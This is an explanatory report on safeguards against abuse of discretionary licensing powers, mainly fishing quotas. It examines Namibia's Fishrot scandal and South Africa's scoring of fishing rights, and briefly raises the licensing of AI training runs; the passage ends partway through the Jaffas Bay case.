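# Safeguards against abuse of licensing powers, from fishing quotas to AI training runs

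## What is a discretionary licence power, and how can it be abused?

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as fishing commercially in national waters, mining a deposit, broadcasting on a radio frequency or serving spirits in a restaurant. Many licences go to anyone who passes a fixed test. Some are scarce because fish or frequencies are limited, so someone in government has to choose who gets them. Where the law leaves that choice to an official's judgement, within limits, the permission is a discretionary licence. Officials with this power have sold licences, kept them for friends and taken them away from opponents. Governments have responded with published criteria, audits, and rules that bar the official who decides from handling the permits or the register of holders. These safeguards have the longest record in natural resources, and that record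 is relevant to a newer proposal that governments license the training of very large AI models.

A fishing quota is a licence to take a stated amount of a limited resource, in this case a number of tonnes of one species. Quotas divide up a total allowable catch, which is the most that all boats together may take from one stock of fish in a given period, usually a year. According to the Council of the EU's *How fishing catch limits and quotas are set*, national ministers in the European Union agree on these totals after the European Commission proposes them, drawing on scientific advice. Long-standing agreements fix each country's share, and each country divides its share among its own fleet. Often the vessel needs a licence too. Open Ownership's *Charting New Waters*, a briefing on the hidden ownership of fishing companies, describes systems in which a firm needs both an authorisation to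 fish and an allocation of quota.

Discretion has legal limits. Quebec's liquor law once allowed a commission to cancel any permit "at its discretion", and the Supreme Court of Canada considered what those words meant in *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959). Justice Rand held that a decision under such a power must rest on "a weighing of considerations pertinent to the object of the administration". By that test, the commission could not refuse a man a permit because of the colour of his hair. Justice Cartwright, in dissent, thought the discretion was unlimited. Outside a few special cases, the legislature had set no grounds for cancelling a permit, so a court had no standard for judging the commission's reasons. He had identified a real difficulty. If a statute lists no grounds, a judge has to infer them from its purpose, and an official can usually think of a reason that seems relevant.

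### Why discretion is worth money

Economists use the word rent for the gap between what a licence is worth to its holder and what the holder pays the state for it. Suppose a minister has a quota of 10,000 tonnes to award, and the state charges 500 a tonne for a right that would fetch 2,000 a tonne on the open market. The winner pays the state 5 million for something worth 20 million, so the minister decides who gets a rent of 15 million. A company that wins the quota by bribing him with 1 million still gains 14 million. If his salary is 50,000 a year, the bribe equals twenty years' pay. Both gain, so neither has much reason to report the bribe, and the treasury and the rival applicants bear the loss.

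The size of the rent depends on the fee as well as on the value of the fish. At a fee of 1,900 a tonne, the same quota would leave a rent of only 1 million. Auctions appeal to governments because competition between bidders passes much of the rent to the state. India's auctions of mining blocks give a rough idea of the sums. Winning bidders pay a premium on top of the ordinary royalty, and IGF and ATAF's *Competitive Bidding* (2022), a draft policy paper from two intergovernmental bodies on mining and tax, puts these premiums at about $2.6 billion from some three dozen mines. Royalties from 405 working mines, auctioned or not, came to about $2.7 billion. If officials had awarded the auctioned blocks for the royalty alone, much of that premium would have stayed with whichever companies they picked. A low fee can be good policy, for instance where a government wants to help coastal villages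 or new firms, but it still creates a rent that someone has the power to hand out.

The corruption scholar Robert Klitgaard, writing for the IMF (1998), summarized the problem as C = M + D − A, meaning corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. A fisheries minister has a monopoly because no other office can issue the quota, and usually has a good deal of discretion too. *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*, on the Global Anticorruption Blog, is among the criticisms of the formula. Its terms have no units, so it is more useful as a checklist of what a reformer might change than as a way to calculate corruption.

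### Six steps in the life of a licence

Bribes for the award itself get most of the attention. But when Yan and Graycar (2020), in *Exploring corruption in fisheries*, examined six cases they also had to deal with lax enforcement, extortion and the negotiation of access for foreign fleets. It helps to follow a licence through its whole life:

1. Set the total: how many tonnes, blocks or frequencies there are to give out.
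2. Write the allocation criteria, the stated grounds for accepting, ranking or refusing applicants.
3. Choose among the applicants.
4. Issue the permit and record it in a register.
5. Monitor whether the holder keeps to its conditions.
6. Renew the licence or revoke it.

Officials have an incentive to set the total higher than the science supports, because a higher total gives them more quota to hand out and more fee income. *Corruption and industrial fishing in Africa* (Standing, 2008) describes agreements under which foreign fleets pay African governments for access, and the payment grows with the number of boats. In 2005 Mauritania's own fisheries institute found that the octopus fleet needed to shrink by roughly a third, but the government cut the European Union's share of that fleet by only 6%. This could have happened without anyone taking a bribe. Officials can also quietly hold back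 part of the total and give it out later, when competitors are unlikely to notice.

At the second step, officials write the favouritism into the rules. A ministry that wants one company to win can require a freezer vessel more than 60 metres long when only that company owns one. Vague rules can serve the same purpose. *Licenses and Concessions*, a handbook chapter from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), describes countries where licence conditions are so broad that officials can read them in any number of ways, and where complaints about a decision end up with the people who made it.

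Officials who choose among applicants can sell the decision, and bribery of this kind is the central allegation in Namibia's fishing-quota scandal. Bribery can happen even when the rules are precise. Truck drivers in Illinois had to pass long and complex tests, but prosecutors found that state workers took bribes to coach applicants or fill in the answers, then passed some of the money to the governor's campaign fund. According to the OSCE, 26 people had pleaded guilty. Even without a bribe, an official may favour a cousin, a party colleague or a company he owns through a chain of other companies. It is therefore important to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on its papers.

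In extortion by delay, unlike bribery, the applicant pays for something he was entitled to anyway. The official can leave the file on his desk, without refusing it, until the applicant realises he has to pay. Survey work by the economists Daniel Kaufmann and Shang-Jin Wei, cited by OSCE, found that firms that paid more in bribes spent more management time on officials. This suggests that such payments don't work as "speed money" that gets a slow bureaucracy moving, as some people claim, and it makes sense if officials can create the delay that they then charge to remove. Bolivia tried treating silence as consent, so that an application for an ordinary certificate succeeded automatically if nobody rejected it within 15 days, although an unqualified applicant could then pay an official to mislay his file. This remedy doesn't suit a scarce quota, because several companies may apply for the same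 tonnes and they can't all be approved by default.

When the office issues and records the permit, the abuses become clerical and harder to see. An official with blank permits and access to the register can issue more tonnes than the total allows, backdate an award, or alter its terms after the competition. Late changes are attractive because the public has stopped watching by then. If a company wins 2,000 tonnes in an open contest and the register shows 3,000 a year later, there may be nothing to check the register against unless someone kept a copy of the original award.

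Officials who monitor licence holders can be paid to ignore violations or to certify compliance. Guinea bans commercial boats from transferring their catch to other ships at sea, so that inspectors can check it in port. Chinese boats fishing there under an access agreement were apparently exempt, according to Standing, who got the information from a campaign group. In 2004, a Tanzanian patrol led authorities to discover 25 European boats fishing illegally in protected waters. A European Commission delegation visited after the arrests, and the owners paid a fine, but the authorities never published the amount. Political pressure and an ordinary settlement are both plausible explanations, and the secrecy makes it impossible to tell which is correct.

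The power to renew or revoke a licence gives the official a different kind of leverage, which can exceed the rent, because an existing holder has already bought the boat and hired the crew, while a refused applicant loses only an opportunity. Rand observed in *Roncarelli* that a holder's livelihood depends more and more on the permit as the years pass. Frank Roncarelli's Montreal restaurant had held a liquor licence for about 34 years, first under his father. He was a Jehovah's Witness and had stood bail for fellow believers in some 380 cases, most of them over the sale of religious tracts without a pedlar's licence. In December 1946 the liquor commission cancelled his permit on the instruction of Maurice Duplessis, Quebec's premier and attorney-general, who declared that Roncarelli would never have another. The restaurant closed about six months later. Roncarelli could sue the commission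 only with the attorney-general's consent, which Duplessis refused, so he sued Duplessis personally. In 1959 the Supreme Court of Canada awarded him $33,123.53. Rand conceded that in most cases of this kind it might be impossible to prove the improper purpose, and Duplessis would probably have escaped liability if he had not announced his to the press.

### Corruption, capture and bad decisions

Suppose the minister in the invented example gives all 10,000 tonnes to one company, and the company does badly. The company may have bribed him, which would be corruption, the abuse of public office for personal gain. Or, without any bribe, the ministry may have relied on the company's data for years while people moved back and forth between the two, until officials came to see the company's interest as the country's. This would be capture, in which a regulator habitually serves some or all of the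 firms it regulates instead of the public. Or the minister may have honestly but wrongly believed the company's promise to build a processing plant, in which case the decision was lawful but bad. These three cases look the same from outside, which is a good reason to make officials record their reasons when they decide.

The distinction is less clear than this in practice. Standing notes that the return for a favour may come years later and involve no money, and he quotes World Bank researchers who write of "legal corruption", meaning undue private influence on policy whether or not it breaks any law. A company that funds a party's campaign and afterwards gets weaker environmental standards would be an example. He also admits that so wide a definition makes it very hard to separate corruption from ordinary politics. The narrower usage seems better for judging safeguards, because an auditor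 can show that an office broke its own rules much more easily than that the wrong people wrote them.

European catch limits show that people can disagree about whether a bad decision is even lawful. For 2025, EU ministers set the pollack limit at 1,199 tonnes, above the 872 tonnes that scientists had advised. FishSec's *EU Fisheries Council decision on TAC and quotas for 2025* (2024) argues that the ministers' decisions also disregarded the EU's own multiannual plan, which would make some of them unlawful. A year later the EU itself objected, in the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025), that most members of a regional fisheries body had opposed a mackerel limit in line with scientific advice. Both complaints were about overfishing, which safeguards against corrupt awards would have done little to prevent.

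### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that different people or bodies should make decisions, hold assets, keep records and check them, so that no single official can do everything. For example, the person who approves a payment should not also keep the chequebook and write up the ledger. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), tells federal managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting. GAO acknowledges that separation cannot prevent all abuse, because two or more employees may collude.

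The three safeguards apply this rule, or support it, at different steps:

| Safeguard | Steps it guards | How |
|---|---|---|
| Published allocation criteria | 2 and 3 | Outsiders can compare the choice with the stated grounds |
| Allocation audit | 3 | An outside body checks whether the licensing office followed its own rules in making awards |
| Compliance audit | 5 | A checker tests whether the holder keeps to the licence conditions |
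| Permit custody | 4 and 6 | The decision-maker cannot issue, alter or cancel a permit alone |

Audits have two rows because checking the licensing office is a different job from checking the licence holder. None of the safeguards does much about step 1. Judicial review is the backstop for all of them. It is a court's power to set aside an official decision that was unlawful, irrational or unfairly made.

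In this report, "permit custody" means control of the unissued permits, of the seals or keys that make them valid, and of the register of who holds them. The term is not a settled one, and this definition differs slightly from GAO's scheme, which would count the register as accounting. The register is included here because an electronic permit may be nothing more than an entry in it, so whoever can edit the register can make a permit.

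A licensing body's separation from ministers is easy to defeat when it exists only on paper. Quebec's liquor law gave the power over permits to a commission outside the attorney-general's department, but the commission had a single member, who held office at the government's pleasure, and two telephone conversations with the premier were enough to overcome this separation. Having too many separate bodies can also be a weakness. *Corruption as a facilitator of illegal fishing*, published by U4, an anti-corruption centre in Norway, describes networks under senior officials that arrange vessel registration, fishing licences and port access together, and exploit the gaps between agencies that do not share information.

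### Why legislatures grant discretion at all

Mechanical rules are a poor way to choose licensees, though given these risks a legislature might prefer to leave officials no choice. One campaign group, whose plan OSCE reprints, wanted to abolish every legal provision that lets the authorities issue permits at their discretion. Under "first come, first served", the licence goes to the first qualified applicant, and Rand thought that fair administration might have to fall back on this rule. IGF and ATAF call it simple to run and the only workable method for exploration where nobody knows what is underground, but they doubt that the first applicant will be the best company to build a large mine. Circumstances also change faster than statutes. A fish stock can collapse between two sessions of parliament, and a rule that anticipates every case would be unreadable and probably wrong. Some evidence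 also suggests that officials can do better work when they have room for judgement.

Some discretionary powers have no good justification. In Geneva, anyone opening a restaurant once needed permission from an inspector, whose only test was whether he thought the restaurant would be economically viable. He turned out to be extorting money from existing restaurateurs and had acquired considerable property in Italy. After he went to jail, the city council was about to appoint a successor when one councillor asked what the post was for. Nobody could name a health or safety reason for it, so the council abolished the post.

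In AI, a training run is the computation that produces a model, often lasting months on thousands of chips. The amount of computation, called compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to a training run or model. For example, a law might require a licence for any run above 10^26 FLOP. Such a threshold determines which runs need permission but, unlike a total allowable catch, sets no overall limit on how many may go ahead.

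## How were Namibia's fishing quotas diverted?

In November 2019, journalists in Namibia and Iceland reported that Namibian politicians and businessmen had taken millions of dollars from Samherji, an Icelandic fishing company, in return for horse mackerel quotas. The affair became known as Fishrot. Ten people, including a former fisheries minister and a former justice minister, now face charges in Windhoek, and no court has decided whether they are guilty. A statute, a High Court judgment and notices in the government gazette record the legal steps, so much of what happened to the quotas is clear without the criminal case.

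### The minister's powers under the Act

The Republic of Namibia's *Marine Resources Act 27 of 2000* (2000) took effect in August 2001. Under it, a company fishing commercially for horse mackerel needs a long-term right to harvest it, a quota for the season and a licence for each vessel. The minister grants all three. He also sets the total allowable catch, after consulting an advisory council.

Section 33(4) lists eleven matters that the minister "may have regard to" when considering an application for a right. Several concern the applicant: whether it is a Namibian citizen, how far Namibians hold beneficial control of it if it is a company, who beneficially owns its vessels, whether it can use the right satisfactorily, and how it performed under any earlier exploratory right. The rest are public goals, including the advancement of people whom discriminatory laws held back before independence,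 regional development, co-operation with other southern African countries, conservation and economic development of the resource, food security, and "socio-economic concerns". The minister can add to the list by regulation.

Section 39 requires him to consider the same matters when he allocates quota. Until 2015 he could allocate it only to holders of a right, or to nominees of a southern African country that had a fisheries agreement with Namibia.

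The list has no weights or order of priority. A minister can choose one company for the jobs it promises and another for its location, and the Act does not require him to explain why he used different criteria. He must notify each applicant of his decision in writing, but he does not have to include his reasons.

### The Namsov judgment

Namsov Fishing Enterprises held a fifteen-year right to horse mackerel. For 2014 the fisheries minister, Bernhard Esau, set the total allowable catch at 350,000 tonnes, allocated 247,800 and kept 102,200 in reserve. In July he released most of the reserve, giving 50,104 tonnes to companies with a right to horse mackerel and 42,000 tonnes to applicants without one. Applicants without a right had already received 16,000 tonnes, so they ended up with about a sixth of the total allowable catch. One of them was the state-owned National Fishing Corporation of Namibia,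 usually called Fishcor.

Namsov's share of the July release was 1,259 tonnes, and it wrote to the ministry to ask what factors and criteria had determined this. According to the ministry's minutes, whose accuracy Namsov disputes, Esau answered that he had considered value addition, job creation, other socio-economic aspects and bilateral relations. He also said, according to the minutes, that Namsov had for years received more than its contribution justified. Namsov and a second company, Atlantic Harvesters, wanted another 15,892 tonnes between them. They said Esau agreed to that amount and then gave them 7,008 tonnes. Esau denied agreeing to anything, and the companies took him to court in September 2014.

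Judge Ueitele decided the case in December 2014 and handed down his judgment on 20 January 2015. In the High Court of Namibia's *Namsov Fishing Enterprises (Pty) Limited v Minister of Fisheries and Marine Resources* (2015), he found three reasons why the companies had no claim to the extra tonnes:

1. Only 10,096 tonnes remained in the reserve, so an award of 15,892 would have broken the total allowable catch. The companies' lawyer argued that the court should leave out the tonnes that Esau had given unlawfully to others. Ueitele refused, because an administrative act is valid until a court sets it aside.
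2. The minister may weigh only the matters in section 33(4) and any that regulations add. The companies had asked for a share in proportion to their ordinary quota and large enough for their needs, and neither proportion nor need is on the list.
3. Even if Esau had made a promise, it could not bind him, because a minister cannot give away his discretion in advance.

The second holding did little to restrain the minister, though it sounds strict. The ruling excluded sharing the reserve in proportion to existing quotas, which would have left him almost nothing to decide. It kept "socio-economic concerns" on the list, and these can justify nearly any award.

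Ueitele agreed with the companies that Esau had no power under section 39 to give horse mackerel quota to Fishcor and two fishing associations, which had no fishing right. He made an exception for a trust that promotes fish consumption, because it did not fish commercially and so needed no right. But Esau had adopted this policy in May 2013, the ministry had told Namsov about it that December, and the companies had not explained why they waited until the following September to sue. Meanwhile, Namsov had made deals to use some of these quotas itself. The court therefore declared the allocations "unlawful and irregular" but did not set them aside. Fishcor kept its quota, and the government knew that it would need a new law to make such allocations safely in future.

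### The amendment of September 2015

Five months later the government had a bill, and Esau (2015), in *Motivation Speech for the First Amendment to the Marine Resources Act*, told parliament that the existing Act was "deficient" because it did not provide for quotas for applicants without a right. Commercial fishing would remain reserved for right holders, he said, and others would receive quota only for non-commercial purposes in the public interest, such as providing fish to people in distress after a flood or drought. He also spoke of "special quotas" to reward organisations that furthered government policy, a much broader purpose than famine relief.

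The president signed the bill on 10 September 2015 and it took effect two weeks later. The Government Gazette of the Republic of Namibia's *Marine Resources Amendment Act, 2015* (2015) contains these changes:

- The definition of a quota no longer requires a right holder to receive it.
- The minister may divide the total allowable catch into commercial, non-commercial and reserve portions (section 38(2)).
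- The state may harvest fish for social, economic or cultural purposes, or for "other governmental objectives", if this serves the public interest. The minister designates the company or person that will do it, on Cabinet's direction (section 3(3)).
- The minister may allocate non-commercial or reserve quota to Fishcor for these objectives, despite the provisions that require a right and list the factors he must consider (section 39(3A)).
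- The minister may ask any applicant for proof that it has paid its fees and taxes, whether it has a conviction under the Act, and "any other matter" he considers relevant (section 39A).

The fourth change removed the legal obstacle that Ueitele had identified. The last change tightened the rules slightly by letting a minister demand a tax certificate, but its final words also seem to allow factors beyond the list that the judge had treated as complete. Cabinet's role is also less secure than it looks, because the requirement for a Cabinet direction appears in section 3(3) but not in section 39(3A), under which the minister allocates the tonnage.

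Some accounts exaggerate what the amendment did. The Institute for Public Policy Research's *After Fishrot* (2022), a briefing paper from a Namibian think tank, lists the minister's power to allocate quotas to right holders among the 2015 changes. But Esau was already using that power in 2013 and 2014, and Ueitele treated it as part of the existing Act. Esau, on the other hand, understated the amendment's effect. In New Era's *Fisheries minister Esau denies added powers*, he dismissed the claim that the bill gave him more power over fishing rights. His denial may be defensible for rights, which the amendment barely touched, but not for quotas.

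A court held that the minister could not give quota to a state company without a right, and within the year parliament passed a section that named the company and allowed exactly that. The judgment very likely prompted at least this section of the bill, although Esau did not mention it in his speech. Namibian Sun's *Is Kawana using the ‘Esau Marine Act’ to allocate rights?* is weaker evidence than the section's wording, because it reports that the amendments followed the court's ruling on Fishcor but does not establish the motive.

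That does not make the bill corrupt, since governments often respond to a defeat in court by changing the law, and a state may have good reasons to keep some fish for emergencies. But prosecutors accused Samherji of influencing the amendment to gain access to the horse mackerel, according to Namibian Sun's *Samherji to be criminally charged*. Esau told a court that he wanted to open the industry to local companies and had no plan to benefit himself.

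### The quota and the money, according to prosecutors

The bribery claims in this section are all untried allegations. Prosecutors brought two cases, which the High Court has joined. The cases involve different ways of getting around the requirement to hold a fishing right.

The Namgomar case appears to have relied on the Act's exception for nominees of neighbouring countries. It did not depend on the 2015 amendment. The Namibian's *Evidence implicates Esau, judge finds* reports a judge's view of the evidence at a bail hearing. On this account, Sacky Shanghala, who chaired Namibia's law reform commission and later became justice minister, signed a letter to the fisheries ministry that contained false information. Based on this letter, Esau nominated an unregistered Angolan company, Namgomar Pesca SA, and approved quotas for it.

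The prosecutor-general says that Esau allocated 50,000 tonnes to Namgomar between 2014 and 2019. Namgomar did not fish this quota itself. It let a Samherji company, Esja Holding, catch the fish for N$500 a tonne (about US$34 at the 2020 exchange rate), according to Namibian Sun's *How Gustavo shared N$38m Namgomar loot*. The state says in court papers that Samherji benefited by at least N$547.6 million, Namibian Sun's *Samherji ‘gained’ N$547m from Fishrot* reports. That figure is the market value of the fish, so if it covers the same 50,000 tonnes, they were worth nearly N$11,000 a tonne. The rent was less than the difference between this price and the fee, because Samherji also had to pay for boats, crew and fuel.

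Namibian Sun's *Govt to fix 'Esau' fishing law* reports the allegation in the Fishcor case that the state company sold horse mackerel quotas to Samherji below market value, and that Samherji paid bribes to Esau and people close to him in exchange. If so, the treasury lost money even though a state company held the quota, because the people who controlled the company could sell it cheaply and take part of the difference for themselves.

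The government made part of this arrangement public. In March 2017 Esau signed an agreement to provide Fishcor with at least 50,000 tonnes of horse mackerel a year for up to fifteen years, and the ministry published it in the Government Gazette as *Amendment of co-operation agreement between Ministry of Fisheries and Marine Resources* (2017). The annual minimum was a seventh of the total catch for 2014. In return, Fishcor and a partner would build a processing plant at Walvis Bay for about N$530 million, with up to 700 jobs at the plant and on its vessels. The notice does not name the partner. It makes the tonnage subject to the scientific catch limit, but if the minister could not supply the fish, he had to supply money instead. Fishcor's chairman, James Hatuikulipi, who is now one of the accused, signed on its behalf. According to the bail judge, Esau had appointed him on Shanghala's recommendation.

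Estimates of the bribes vary with what they cover. New Era's *Judge* puts the bribes in the Namgomar case alone at N$103.6 million or more, and nine of the accused face charges over it. Undercurrent News' *Samherji subsidiaries paid $11.4m to Fishrot accused, alleges chief Namibian prosecutor* (2020) puts payments from Samherji's Namibian subsidiaries to five of the accused at just under N$170 million. These sums probably overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

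Companies with lawful fishing rights lost quota as Fishcor gained it. Namsov closed its Walvis Bay operation in 2018, and 500 to 700 people lost their jobs, according to Namibian Sun. A later study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, as described by The Namibian, puts the job losses at Namsov at 1,000 or more and dates the cuts in its quota from 2014. The 2014 date fits the court record, which shows that Fishcor was already receiving quota before parliament authorised this. The diversion through Fishcor began before the 2015 amendment, which made it lawful on its face and probably easier to continue.

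### What the accused answer, and where the cases stand

Esau says that others deceived him. In his bail application, he said he regretted blindly trusting his officials. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reports his testimony that his co-accused, in particular Fishcor's former chief executive Mike Nghipunya, used his name to distribute and sell quotas. Shanghala, who had not entered a plea, called the charges "laughable" in court, according to Nampa's *Charges are laughable, nonsensical*. In *Shanghala v S* (2022), a bail case in the High Court of Namibia, he, Hatuikulipi and another accused, Pius Mwatelulo, declared their innocence and argued that the Anti-Corruption Commission had investigated them unlawfully. Judge Ueitele heard this case too and refused them bail.

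Three Samherji executives deny any part in the affair. In Namibian Sun's *Samherji says Nam revenue was pocket change* (2021), they urge Namibia to pursue the whistleblower, Jóhannes Stefánsson, who used to head the company's Namibian operations, instead of them. The company has conceded less serious failings, stating that the agreements behind the payments "should have been precise and formal" (Namibian Sun, *Samherji apologises for Fishrot corruption*).

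The Namibian case has moved slowly. Authorities arrested the main suspects in November 2019, and the case has been before the High Court since April 2021. The ten accused face 42 counts, and the state may call up to 340 witnesses, according to Namibian Sun's *Fishrot lawyers fight govt over 'joke' legal aid pay*. In January 2026 a judge ruled that the trial should begin in March, according to New Era's *Fishrot trial starts in March*. In September, though, Shanghala and three others were asking another judge to stop the prosecution while they challenged the investigation. The state's counsel called this the latest in a series of delaying moves. The judge expects to rule on 3 February 2027, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026). Separately, Ricardo Gustavo, who represented Namgomar's Namibian company, complains that the charges lump the accused together and that he cannot tell from them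 what he personally is alleged to have done. The court will hear his request for details on 11 November 2026, allAfrica reports.

By November 2022, a district prosecutor in Iceland had been investigating for about three years without charging anyone, according to the Institute for Public Policy Research.

### Which safeguards failed

Namibia's criteria for allocating quotas were loose, and parliament removed them for Fishcor. From September 2015 the minister needed only a "governmental objective", which almost any award to a state company could claim. Section 33(4) still applied to the Namgomar quotas, including its criteria on who controls a company and whether it can use the quota it receives. A company that did not legally exist should have failed both. If the allegations are true, the minister did not apply the criteria, and nobody else was responsible for checking.

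The Marine Resources Advisory Council could not have checked the minister. The permanent secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, chairs it, and the minister appoints all the other members: one from his own staff, five experts, and five people from the industry or its workforce. He has to ask for the council's advice on the total catch and on fees, but the Act does not require him to consult it about who gets the quota. Members need the minister's consent to disclose most of what they learn, and can go to prison for up to two years if they break this rule.

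The most striking failure is the register, because the law provided for a good one. Section 43 requires the permanent secretary to record every right, quota and vessel licence, and to let any person inspect the entries. Yet the Institute for Public Policy Research found in 2022, three years after the scandal broke, that the public had no access to a list of the companies with rights and quotas or of the licensed vessels. Nobody published the companies' beneficial owners either, although the minister may consider beneficial control when choosing between applicants. The ministry that awarded the quotas also kept the register, so it faced little risk if it failed to let the public inspect it.

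An open register might not have exposed the scheme. The quota entries would have named Namgomar or Fishcor, because a company can let another catch its fish without transferring the quota. To see whose boats were fishing, an outsider would have needed to compare these entries with the vessel licences. Journalists and competitors willingly do this kind of work when they have the records, and Namsov had already asked for a list of the allocations in July 2014.

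The Act requires the Auditor-General to examine the accounts of two funds that receive levies from the industry, but it does not require him to check whether the minister followed section 33(4). An auditor could have approved both funds' accounts every year while the ministry gave away fish worth many times more than the funds. The Act's bribery offence is also aimed at the wrong level, since it covers inspectors, observers and certain ministry staff but leaves the minister to the general law on corruption.

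Fishcor also had little independence from the minister. It had its own board and chief executive, but the minister chose the chairman. Quebec's premier could similarly dominate a liquor commission with a single member. According to prosecutors, the people who decided on the quota were working with those who received it and those who sold it on.

The scheme was exposed from outside this system, by reporting in 2019 based on Stefánsson's disclosures and more than 30,000 leaked documents. Al Jazeera journalists posing as Chinese investors had also filmed Esau asking for a US$200,000 donation to the ruling party, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Namibia’s Fishrot trial will test the scales of justice*. Esau and Shanghala resigned from the cabinet soon after the story broke.

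### The dispute over changing the law

Most Namibian officials agree that Fishrot was a disaster, but they disagree about whether the Act was to blame. Albert Kawana, who succeeded Esau, spoke in January 2020 of reversing the amendments. Yet in Kathindi's *Nothing wrong with Marine Act changes*, he supports them and blames the people who used them corruptly. He has also claimed to allocate rights and quotas under the 2000 Act, not the version amended in 2015. This makes little legal sense, because the 2015 law amended the 2000 Act itself, leaving only one version in force. Kawana could decline to use the new powers, but a later minister could use them again.

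His defence of the amendments has some merit, because a government that can never depart from the ordinary allocation would struggle to feed people quickly after a drought. But section 39(3A) goes well beyond emergencies. A narrower law could name the emergency, limit the tonnage and the period, and forbid resale, and still have allowed the drought relief that Esau described to parliament.

The Anti-Corruption Commission wants the Act amended, Namibian Sun reports. The commission gives its reasons most clearly in its national strategy for 2021 to 2025, which commits Namibia to bring its fisheries laws up to international standards and to allocate rights and quotas transparently and fairly. The fisheries ministry is responsible for carrying this out. In October 2021 its executive director, Annely Haiphene, said the ministry was "under no pressure" to amend the Act, though it had a deadline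 for consulting the industry.

The Institute for Public Policy Research objects to all of the minister's power, including the parts that predate 2015. It considers the list of factors so loose that he can ignore it. This is a stronger reading than Ueitele's, but perhaps closer to what happened in practice. The institute wants the law to set proper selection criteria, a committee to decide instead of the minister, and the companies' owners to be made public. It also suspects that members of parliament have a personal reason to keep the current system. In 2018 The Namibian counted 20 members from the ruling party and three from the opposition with interests in fishing companies.

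Matti Amukwa, who chairs the confederation of fishing associations, told The Namibian that the quota for "governmental objectives" was meant only for emergencies and crises. He argued that the government, as the largest holder, had created a parallel industry by issuing this quota to companies and individuals without fishing rights. His members would gain if that quota were returned to them, but his description matches the practice that Ueitele ruled unlawful in the Namsov case. Derek Klazen, the minister at the time, was visibly annoyed that industry leaders had complained in public.

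The government has auctioned some of this quota since 2020, but parliament has not changed the underlying power. The Republic of Namibia's *Marine Resources Act, 2001* (2001), the latest consolidated text of the same statute, is dated by the year the statute came into force and lists no amendment after September 2015.

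## Do published allocation criteria restrain the decision-maker?

Namibia's minister had a list of eleven factors that almost any award would have fitted. A stricter system gives an official less discretion. Eligibility tests remove applicants who cannot lawfully hold the licence. The rest are scored on stated factors and ranked by weighted total. A pass mark may exclude low scorers even when quota is left. The official then gives each applicant written reasons, which a court can compare with the published rules.

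When an allocation formula is published, a losing applicant can redo the arithmetic and take any discrepancy to a judge. A minister can still sign an award that ignores the formula, but one who expects a challenge has a reason to follow it. This restrains the minister only if the formula was settled before he knew who had applied.

### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose two companies apply for one quota, and assessors score them out of ten on experience, local ownership and investment.

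| | Experience | Local ownership | Investment | Total at 50/25/25 | Total at 25/50/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.0 | 5.75 |
| Applicant B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.25 | 7.0 |

Suppose applicants A and B are competing for a quota, and investment counts for 25% of the total score, with the rest split between experience and local ownership. A leads by 4 points on experience, trails by 4 on ownership and trails by 1 on investment. A wins if experience counts for half the total, and B wins if ownership does. Both sets of weights are easy to defend. If the weight on experience is w, A's overall lead is 4w − 4(0.75 − w) − 0.25, or 8w − 3.25, which is zero when w is about 0.41. A weight of 42% on experience gives the quota to A, and 40% gives it to B. Nobody could tell from the weights alone that an official had chosen them to produce a particular winner, so the official must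 fix them before applications open.

The scoring scale also needs to be fixed in advance. If assessors decide afterwards that B's years at sea deserve a 7 instead of a 5, B's total under the first set of weights rises to 7.25 and overtakes A's. A pass mark can also decide the contest. If it were 6, A would fail under the second set of weights. A deadline can have the same effect. India's telecoms ministry moved its cut-off date after companies had applied, and the Supreme Court later cancelled the licences.

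### South Africa's scoring system

South Africa has one of the most detailed scoring systems for fishing rights. By law, the fisheries minister grants the rights but may delegate this power to an official known as the delegated authority. A disappointed applicant can appeal to the minister and then go to the High Court.

The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Invitation to Apply for Rights to Undertake Commercial Fishing* (2021) contains the rules for the latest large round, with a general policy for all fisheries and separate policies for each. The general policy sorts applicants into those who held rights in the same fishery between 2006 and 2020 (Category A), those who held rights only in other fisheries (Category B) and new entrants (Category C). Applicants in every category first face exclusion tests. The department rejects anyone who is not tax compliant, applies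 twice in one fishery or submits false information. It may also exclude a company that contacts the minister or the delegated authority directly about its application.

Applicants who pass these tests get weighted scores for experience, investment, reliance on fishing for income, compliance with fisheries law, access to a suitable vessel, and jobs. Existing holders also get a score for how much of their past quota they caught. "Transformation", South Africa's term for opening the industry to people whom apartheid excluded, has 21 sub-items for Category A alone, from black ownership to the appointment of a skills development facilitator.

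Despite this detail, the general policy left much undecided. It omitted the weights, which were still to be "developed and designed", so an applicant could not have worked out its likely score from this document alone. The government published the policy on 19 November 2021, three days before applications opened. The policy is also inconsistent about late applications: under one clause the department will accept none, while under another it "may" exclude them. The delegated authority can break ties using unscored factors or different weights. The minister can hold back part of the catch for appeals or for "any other priority matter".

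The department announced the results on 28 February 2022. It had received 2,473 applications in nine fisheries, according to the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Forestry, Fisheries and Environment concludes 2021/2022 Fishing Rights Allocation Process* (2022). For each fishery, it published the applicants' final scores and allocations with an explanation of how it had calculated the scores, and it promised each applicant an individual scoresheet. Namibia's ministry gave Namsov far less information. The department also reported that an independent observer had found the application process "substantially free, fair, and transparent", despite faults in the online system that forced two extensions. That finding covered how people applied, while the courts later focused more on how the department scored them.

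### The Jaffas Bay judgment

Jaffas Bay Fishing held sardine and anchovy rights until they expired at the end of 2020. In the new round it received an anchovy right but no sardine right. The delegated authority excluded its application for the fifteen-year sardine right because no tax certificate was attached, and also scored it 49.18%, below the pass mark of 50%. The company appealed to the minister, Barbara Creecy, who refused the application again in December 2023. Judge Mantame set her decision aside in *Jaffas Bay Fishing CC v Minister of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment* (2025).

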